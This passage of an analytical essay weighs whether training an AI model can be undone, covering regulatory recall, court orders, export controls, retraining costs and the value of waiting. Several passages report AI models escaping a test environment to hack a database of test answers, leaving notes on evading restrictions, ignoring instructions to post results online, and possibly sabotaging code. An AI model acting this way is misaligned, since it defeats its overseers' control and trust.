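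The Commission can first evaluate the model and can demand access to do so. It can then discuss the problem with the provider, which may offer to fix it. Although the power is worded as a "request", a provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act defines recall of an AI system, such as a chatbot built on a model, as getting the system back from those who use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. Withdrawal only prevents further supply. The Act does not define either term for models, and a provider would have no way to disable weights that strangers had already downloaded.

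Article 93 also doesn't mention destroying the weights. A provider could take its model off the European market, keep every copy and continue to serve customers elsewhere. If a model were dangerous enough to threaten people across borders, the remaining copies could still harm Europeans.

In a 2024 opinion on EU data-protection law, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, said those regulators could order a developer to erase a model trained on unlawfully processed personal data if erasure was proportionate. Like the FTC's orders, this remedy depends on how the developer obtained or used the data.

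### Whom can an order reach?

A court order works best against someone the court can identify, fine and, if necessary, imprison. As a model spreads, a smaller share of its holders fits that description.

| Who holds the copy | What an order could achieve | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | End the service and have staff delete the stored copies | Copies that staff overlooked or hid |
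| A partner | Make the developer end the license and ask for deletion, or bind the partner directly | The partner's copy, until the partner cooperates |
| A download site or hosting company | Remove the page or stop serving the model | Every copy already downloaded |
| Someone who downloaded the weights | Make that person delete the file, if a court can find them and has authority over them | Everyone else's copies |

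For a hosted model, one order can stop public use. The hypothetical developer with 251 copies controls 250 of them, and its staff could begin deleting those the same day. A government that doubted the result would still face the problems of proving that no copy is left.

For a downloaded model, the same order would cover only a tiny share of the copies. Wilf-Townsend explains that court orders don't normally bind people who weren't part of the case. If a judge told Meta to delete LLaMA, the order would not apply to the millions of copies other people hold or the software that tens of thousands of developers have built with the model.

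He is unsure how a judge should respond. An order that leaves the harm in place may not be worth the damage it does to the company. But a company that worsened the harm by spreading the model shouldn't benefit from doing so. Damages might compensate the plaintiff, but he concludes that individual lawsuits may not be able to solve the problem.

Even if courts got 99% of a model's 100,000 downloaders to delete it, 1,000 copies would remain, and any of them could be uploaded again. Orders against large download sites and hosting companies are more practical, but like the takedowns described earlier, they would mainly affect casual users.

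### Can governments act before the weights spread?

Orders reach so few copies after a release that governments have a strong reason to intervene earlier. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but "only at the right chokepoints".

In June 2026, a directive led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Khawam explains that it required a license to export either model to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Such a control can be effective when one company holds the weights. If Anthropic had already published them, the directive could not have disabled any downloaded copies.

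A government could plausibly limit the spread of an open-weight model through download sites and cloud companies, because many people depend on a few of them. It could require a site to block users in certain countries, or forbid a cloud company from running the model for certain customers. But a user could download the file through a connection in another country, and a foreign site could host its own copy. Such controls would probably slow the spread most in the first days, before many copies exist elsewhere.

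An earlier US rule, issued in January 2025, would have required licenses to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted weights that were already public. The government announced in May 2025, shortly before companies were due to comply, that it would scrap the rule.

Requiring a license before publishing model weights would also raise a free-speech question under the First Amendment in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections.

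The closest precedents concern source code, the instructions that programmers write. In 2000, a US appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The case for protecting weights is weaker in one respect, because software sets them automatically and nobody can read them as a programmer reads code. But researchers publish weights to share their results, and others learn by studying and altering the model.

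If courts treat weights as speech, a licensing system would restrain speech before publication, which US judges view with particular suspicion. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a quick decision, prompt court review, and proof from the censor that the film was unprotected. Similar safeguards could prevent an agency from blocking a harmless model by never answering the application.

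If an agency wrongly blocks a release, a court can later allow it, although the developer and researchers will have lost time. But no later ruling can bring back the copies people download when an agency wrongly allows a release. This difference is a good argument for a short delay while someone tests a potentially dangerous model, but a much weaker one for an indefinite ban on models that nobody has shown to be dangerous.

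Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that a provider can withdraw a service that answers queries, but not weights it has shared. European privacy regulators have to deal with this difference too. The paper examines draft guidelines, published by the EDPB for consultation in July 2026, under which data counts as anonymous only if the chance of identifying any individual is insignificant. That chance can grow as techniques improve, and the data should then count as personal again.

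A developer might therefore release a model that passed every available test of anonymity, and two years later someone might invent a way to extract people's details from it. By then, it would be too late to withdraw the weights.

The quality of the test before release is therefore very important. Brännvall and colleagues warn that a failed attempt to extract personal data may mean only that the attempt was too weak. In their example, a test wrongly flags one record in a thousand. A developer who trained the model on 1,000 records would expect one false flag, so real leaks affecting a few people might not stand out.

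They also consider a person who asks a company to erase their data after the company has released a model. The company's earlier test covered all the records together, so it provides little information about this one person. If the company has since deleted the training data, it can't repeat the comparison. The researchers want regulators to treat such tests like laboratory measurements, with a stated error and a stated limit on how small a leak they can detect.

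## If every copy were destroyed, would the decision to train be undone?

Destroying every copy of a model, including the backups, the partner's copy and any stolen copies, would not undo the decision to train it. The developer's staff would still know how they made it, and the model may already have written code, answered customers or produced training data for its successors.

Whether the decision to train is irreversible depends on what someone wants to restore. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, recognizes "many gradations of irreversibility" and gives the example of a forest cleared for farming. A new forest grown there can look much like the old one, but its ecology will differ. The effects of training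 a model also vary in how hard they are to undo.

### Rebuilding the same model

A model's weights are the result of a calculation, and anyone who repeats it exactly will get the same weights. Doing so requires the starting weights, the same data in the same order, the software and the settings for each step. Deleting the final weights leaves all of these in place unless staff erase them too.

Repeating a training run exactly is difficult because GPUs round their results. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and these small differences grow over thousands of steps. Abdullah X's replay system rebuilt a 2.8-billion-parameter model bit for bit by fixing the order of the examples, resetting the random-number generators for every small batch and restricting the software to repeatable operations.

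The log and the list of examples for that model took up about 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint. Staff who search for forgotten weights by looking for very large files would miss these records. The records are useless without the training data and the starting checkpoint, but in this experiment both came from public sources. A developer that deleted the finished model but kept the records could have recreated the model.

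Rebuilding the model took 53 minutes, the same as the original run. An exact rebuild therefore saves no computing unless a later checkpoint survives, but the developer doesn't have to repeat the failed experiments that usually come before a successful run.

Abdullah X continued training existing models on a single GPU, and hasn't shown that the method works when many GPUs combine their results, as they do in training a leading model. The method also requires the same software versions, the same type of GPU and a log kept from the start. Exactly rebuilding one of today's leading models is therefore probably impossible.

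But someone who wants a model's abilities doesn't need the same weights. A new run with the same data and methods should produce a model about as capable, even if every weight differs slightly. The developer also has good reason to keep the data and code, because it will probably reuse much of both for its next model.

### Training an equivalent model later

Even if the developer erases the data and code, other people can train an equivalent model, and this gets cheaper every year. If the cost falls by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years:

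cost = original cost ÷ gᵗ

After three years, a $100 million run would cost about $3.7 million at a threefold improvement each year, or about $0.5 million at a sixfold improvement.

Kembery cites an estimate that algorithms improve 2.7-fold each year, with a range from 1.9-fold to 4.8-fold. Kembery also cites a projection of total training cost that works out to a change of about fourfold a year.

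| Source of the rate | Improvement per year | Cost of a $100 million run after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms, slow end of the range | 1.9-fold | About $15 million |
| Better algorithms, central estimate | 2.7-fold | $5.1 million |
| Total training cost, projection | 4-fold | $1.6 million |
| Better algorithms, fast end of the range | 4.8-fold | $0.9 million |
| A still faster rate, for comparison | 6-fold | $0.5 million |

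These sums leave out salaries and the cost of collecting data, and they apply only to someone with access to the newest methods. Still, a model that only a few companies could afford to train might be affordable for a university or a well-funded criminal group three years later.

Deleting a model therefore delays the spread of its abilities without preventing it. If the best open-weight models continue to trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months, anyone could download a rough equivalent of a deleted leading model within about a year. The delay would be much longer if other developers refrained from training such models.

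### Could people forget how to make one?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented. Explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, is very hard to eliminate once it has spread widely. But designing the weapons also takes tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and pass on in person, like the ability to ride a bicycle. If nobody designed nuclear weapons for long enough, the people with that skill would die without training successors. Later designers would have to reinvent much of the technology, even if they had the old drawings.

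*Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), which reprints the article, suggests that a gap of about two generations might be enough. It also describes how badly physicists underestimated the work at Los Alamos during the Second World War. In May 1942 the laboratory's future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory included 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

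Many of the difficulties were practical. The scientists expected to buy a gun from the military that could drive two pieces of bomb material together, but no existing gun was fast, small and light enough, so they designed most of it themselves. In 1944 they discovered that plutonium from reactors would probably start reacting too early in such a gun, so they had to abandon the plutonium version.

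A detailed description of a finished atomic bomb saved other countries less time than one might expect. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi, explains that the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description in June 1945. Soviet designers tried to copy the bomb with Stalin's full support, but they needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken, partly because they had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American project.

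A stolen weight file is far more useful than the description Fuchs handed over, because its holder can run the model without any of the skill that went into training it. The need for tacit knowledge therefore offers little protection while a copy exists. It matters only after the last copy is gone, when someone who wants the model back has to choose the data, set up thousands of GPUs and work out why a training run is failing.

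MacKenzie concedes that the argument has limits even for nuclear weapons. Later designers know roughly how hard the task is, they can learn relevant skills in civilian nuclear power and other military work, and they may find a simpler way to build a crude bomb. These limits apply even more strongly to AI. Engineers who train a permitted model practice nearly all the skills they would need for a forbidden one, and cheaper training gives them simpler routes to the same result.

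When one developer deletes one model, its engineers keep practicing their skills on the next model or at a competitor. Ritchie (2023) argues in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that making disarmament as irreversible as possible means taking apart a whole system of materials, skills, meanings and institutions. To achieve something similar in AI, the entire industry would have to stop training advanced models for many years.

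AI models may also preserve some of the skill. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Anthropic announced in June 2026 that its Claude models wrote over 80% of its internal code. MacKenzie and Spinardi assumed that tacit knowledge dies with the people who have it. If a surviving model can do much of an engineer's work, part of that knowledge is now in a copyable file. It is unclear how much of an experienced researcher's judgment such a model captures.

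### What the model has already done

Deleting a model doesn't undo its work. If it wrote part of the company's software, that software keeps running. Transformer reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power used for writing internal AI code grew a hundredfold in six months.

Most of that code is probably ordinary, but a company that deletes a model for behaving dangerously has to ask whether it can trust the code the model wrote. Transformer warns that a capable model could sabotage research in small ways, such as altering some numbers or burying inconvenient results. Suppose such a model wrote 8 million lines of code. Checking them at 500 lines an hour would take 16,000 hours, or about eight years of work for one person. A team could check only the most sensitive parts but might miss something.

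A model can also leave messages. Transformer cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, with instructions on how agents could free themselves from the company's restrictions. Deleting that model would not delete the notes, and a page of text is much harder to find than a weight file.

Some effects reach people outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into a Hugging Face database that contained the answers to the test. Deleting the models would stop them from doing it again, but Hugging Face would still have to find and repair the damage.

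Developers also commonly train one model on text written by another, and the new model may inherit some of the original's abilities and faults. A billion tokens of a model's answers take up only about 4 gigabytes. Customers may have saved answers too and trained their own models on them.

To remove this influence, a developer would have to retrain each later model without the older model's answers. The replay system in Abdullah X's experiments can do this for selected examples. It returns to the last checkpoint before the first of them appeared and repeats the training from there, leaving them out. If *m* examples were scattered at random through the run, the average share of the run it has to repeat is:

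share repeated ≈ m / (m + 1)

Removing the effect of one unwanted example means repeating half the training run on average. With 20 examples, the average share is about 95%, and with 203 it is 99.5%. A developer that had mixed millions of a model's answers into its training data would have to repeat almost the whole run, then do the same for any model that had learned from the model it trained.

### Does the argument for irreversibility hold?

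The case that nobody can reliably reverse a decision to train can be set out in four steps:

1. Training creates files that people can copy.
2. A copy may escape without anyone noticing.
3. Nobody can recall an escaped copy.
4. Therefore, a developer can't reliably reverse a decision to train.

The first step is true of almost every model today, from its first checkpoint. Encrypted checkpoints and hardware that blocks the export of weights could make it less true, at least for outsiders.

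The second step is harder to assess because it is stated as a possibility, with no estimate of how likely it is. The public leaks of LLaMA and miqu are little help in estimating how often weights leak unnoticed from a developer's own systems, and logs that show no sign of a leak can't rule one out.

People outside the company have even less information. Transformer describes an unreleased OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI apparently disclosed the incident at least ten weeks later. The model did not publish its weights. Transformer discusses a model copying its own weights to an outside server as a possibility.

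The third step has exceptions. Police may catch a thief before the thief makes a second copy, or the developer may have destroyed the only key to a stolen encrypted file. If the escape goes unnoticed, only destroying the key can help, because nobody will be looking for the thief.

The conclusion follows if "reliably" means that the developer can never be certain, but it doesn't follow that every deletion fails. If nobody copied the weights and the developer erased all of its own files, the model is gone, even if the developer can't prove it. A company that wants to reduce the risk of theft should still delete the model if there is a 99% chance that no copy has escaped.

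The argument also doesn't show that an escaped copy will cause harm. Whoever holds the copy needs suitable hardware and a reason to use it, and the model has to enable something dangerous that freely available models don't.

### How the chance of escape grows

The second step becomes more useful with a number attached. Suppose that weights in storage have a constant hazard *h*, meaning the rate at which copies escape per year. The chance that at least one copy has escaped after *T* years is:

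chance of escape = 1 − exp(−h × T)

The formula comes from multiplying the chances of getting through each short period without an escape. At a hazard of 2% a year, the chance of getting through one day is 1 − 0.02/365. Multiplying the daily chances over ten years gives about an 82% chance of no escape, so the chance of an escape is about 18%.

The table applies the formula to three imaginary hazards.

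| Hazard per year | After 3 months | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 5.8% | 18% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 26% | 63% |

Suppose 1,000 developers each store a model whose hazard of escape is 2% a year. About 181 of the models will escape if the developers all keep them for ten years, compared with about five if they all delete them after three months. Early deletion therefore prevents about 176 escapes, but it doesn't reverse the five that happen before it, and the developers may not know which models escaped.

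The hazard probably falls once the model no longer runs on many servers. If it is 10% in the first year and 0.5% in each of the next nine, the hazards add up to 14.5%, which gives a 13.5% chance of escape over the ten years. A developer that deletes the model after the first year has already run a 9.5% risk, so deletion removes only about four percentage points. This limits how much deletion can help in the scenario that worries Häggström, in which a developer discovers the danger only after releasing the model.

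The formula also treats every escape as equally bad, but an old model is worth less to a thief, so escapes in the first years matter most.

Deleting one developer's model also has less effect if competitors have similar models. If five developers each keep an equally dangerous model for ten years, with a 2% annual hazard of escape, and the escapes are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one model escapes. If one of the five deletes its model early, the chance falls only to about 55%.

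Nobody knows the real hazard, and it would take a long time to measure. Suppose ten developers each guard a model for ten years and none escapes. That would be good evidence that the hazard is below about 3% a year, but it couldn't distinguish 2% from 0.1%. Even that conclusion assumes the developers noticed every escape.

### When is it worth waiting to train?

If deletion may fail, a developer has more reason to think carefully before training. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied this kind of choice in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They argued that economists often treated uncertain environmental damage as if it were certain. They also introduced what economists now call quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

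The OECD explains the idea with a forest that its owner can clear for farming now or leave standing. The owner knows what crops would earn but not how valuable the forest is. An owner who waits can keep the forest if it turns out to contain valuable genetic information, or still clear it if it turns out to be worth little. An owner who clears it immediately loses that choice. *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) summarizes Arrow and Fisher's result that people who can expect to learn more should be more cautious about an irreversible step than people who can't.

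In a simple version of their model, the owner should act now only if the benefit of acting early is greater than the expected loss in the cases where they would later want to reverse the decision. For a developer deciding whether to train a model, this gives:

train now if B > p × L

*B* is the extra benefit of having the model a year sooner, *p* is the chance that the model turns out to be so dangerous that the developer regrets training it, and *L* is the loss in that case.

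Suppose having the model a year sooner is worth $20 million. After that year, a safe model brings benefits of $100 million, while a dangerous one causes a loss of $500 million. There is a 10% chance the model is dangerous, and the developer would find out whether it is by waiting a year.

| Choice | Calculation, in millions of dollars | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Never train | 0 | $0 |
| Train now | 20 + 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 | $60 million |
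| Wait a year, then train only if safe | 0.9 × 100 | $90 million |

A developer that compares only the first two choices will train now. If it also considers the third, it will find that waiting is worth $30 million more. This difference is the quasi-option value. The calculation compares only average results, so it doesn't assume that the developer dislikes risk.

The answer changes if the developer can undo the decision. Suppose it could discover the danger soon after training and prevent 80% of the loss by deleting the model before anyone copied it. The expected loss would fall from $50 million to $10 million, and training now would be worth $100 million, more than waiting. In this example, deletion must prevent at least 60% of the loss for training now to be as good as waiting. Better security and a well-rehearsed deletion plan can therefore justify training earlier, but only if they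 work.

The comparison with the forest also has a serious weakness, because developers often learn what a model can do only by training and testing it, while a botanist can study a forest without cutting it down. The OECD points out that delay gains nothing if it doesn't reduce the uncertainty. If the developer in the example waits a year, learns nothing and trains anyway, its expected value falls to $40 million, less than if it had trained at once.

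A developer can learn some things without training the full model. It can test smaller models, study the models that competitors have released, and hire people to attack its own security. It can also train in stages and test each checkpoint. Each stage creates weights that someone could steal, but an early checkpoint is less capable than the finished model. If the tests reveal a danger, the developer can stop before creating the most dangerous version.

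Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. The OECD makes this point about climate policy, where neither the money spent on cutting emissions nor the climate that existed before the warming can be recovered. If a model would have helped researchers find a drug a year sooner, some patients will die during the delay. If it would have found software flaws, attackers may use them first. In the example, if having the model a year sooner were worth $60 million instead of $20 million, the developer should train now.

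Competition also weakens the case for waiting alone. If a rival is about to train an equally dangerous model, one developer's delay may prevent only a small part of the harm. A delay that prevents 30% of the expected loss saves $15 million but costs $20 million. If all the developers waited, they could avoid the whole loss, which is a strong argument for an agreement between them but a weaker one for a single company to stop.

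Research on other decisions gives little guidance on how large the value of waiting might be. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. In a survey of 158 people about water quality in Clear Lake, Iowa, the value of waiting for more information was, on average, more than 75% of what they would pay to improve the water. For AI, the result depends mostly on *p* and *L*, and experts disagree widely about both.

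The same reasoning applies when a developer decides how to release a finished model. Suppose the figures in the example describe that choice. If the developer hosts the model and can prevent 80% of the loss by shutting it down, releasing it now is worth $100 million, compared with $90 million for waiting. If the developer publishes the weights and can prevent only 5% of the loss by withdrawing them, releasing now is worth $62.5 million, so the developer should wait for the test results before publishing.
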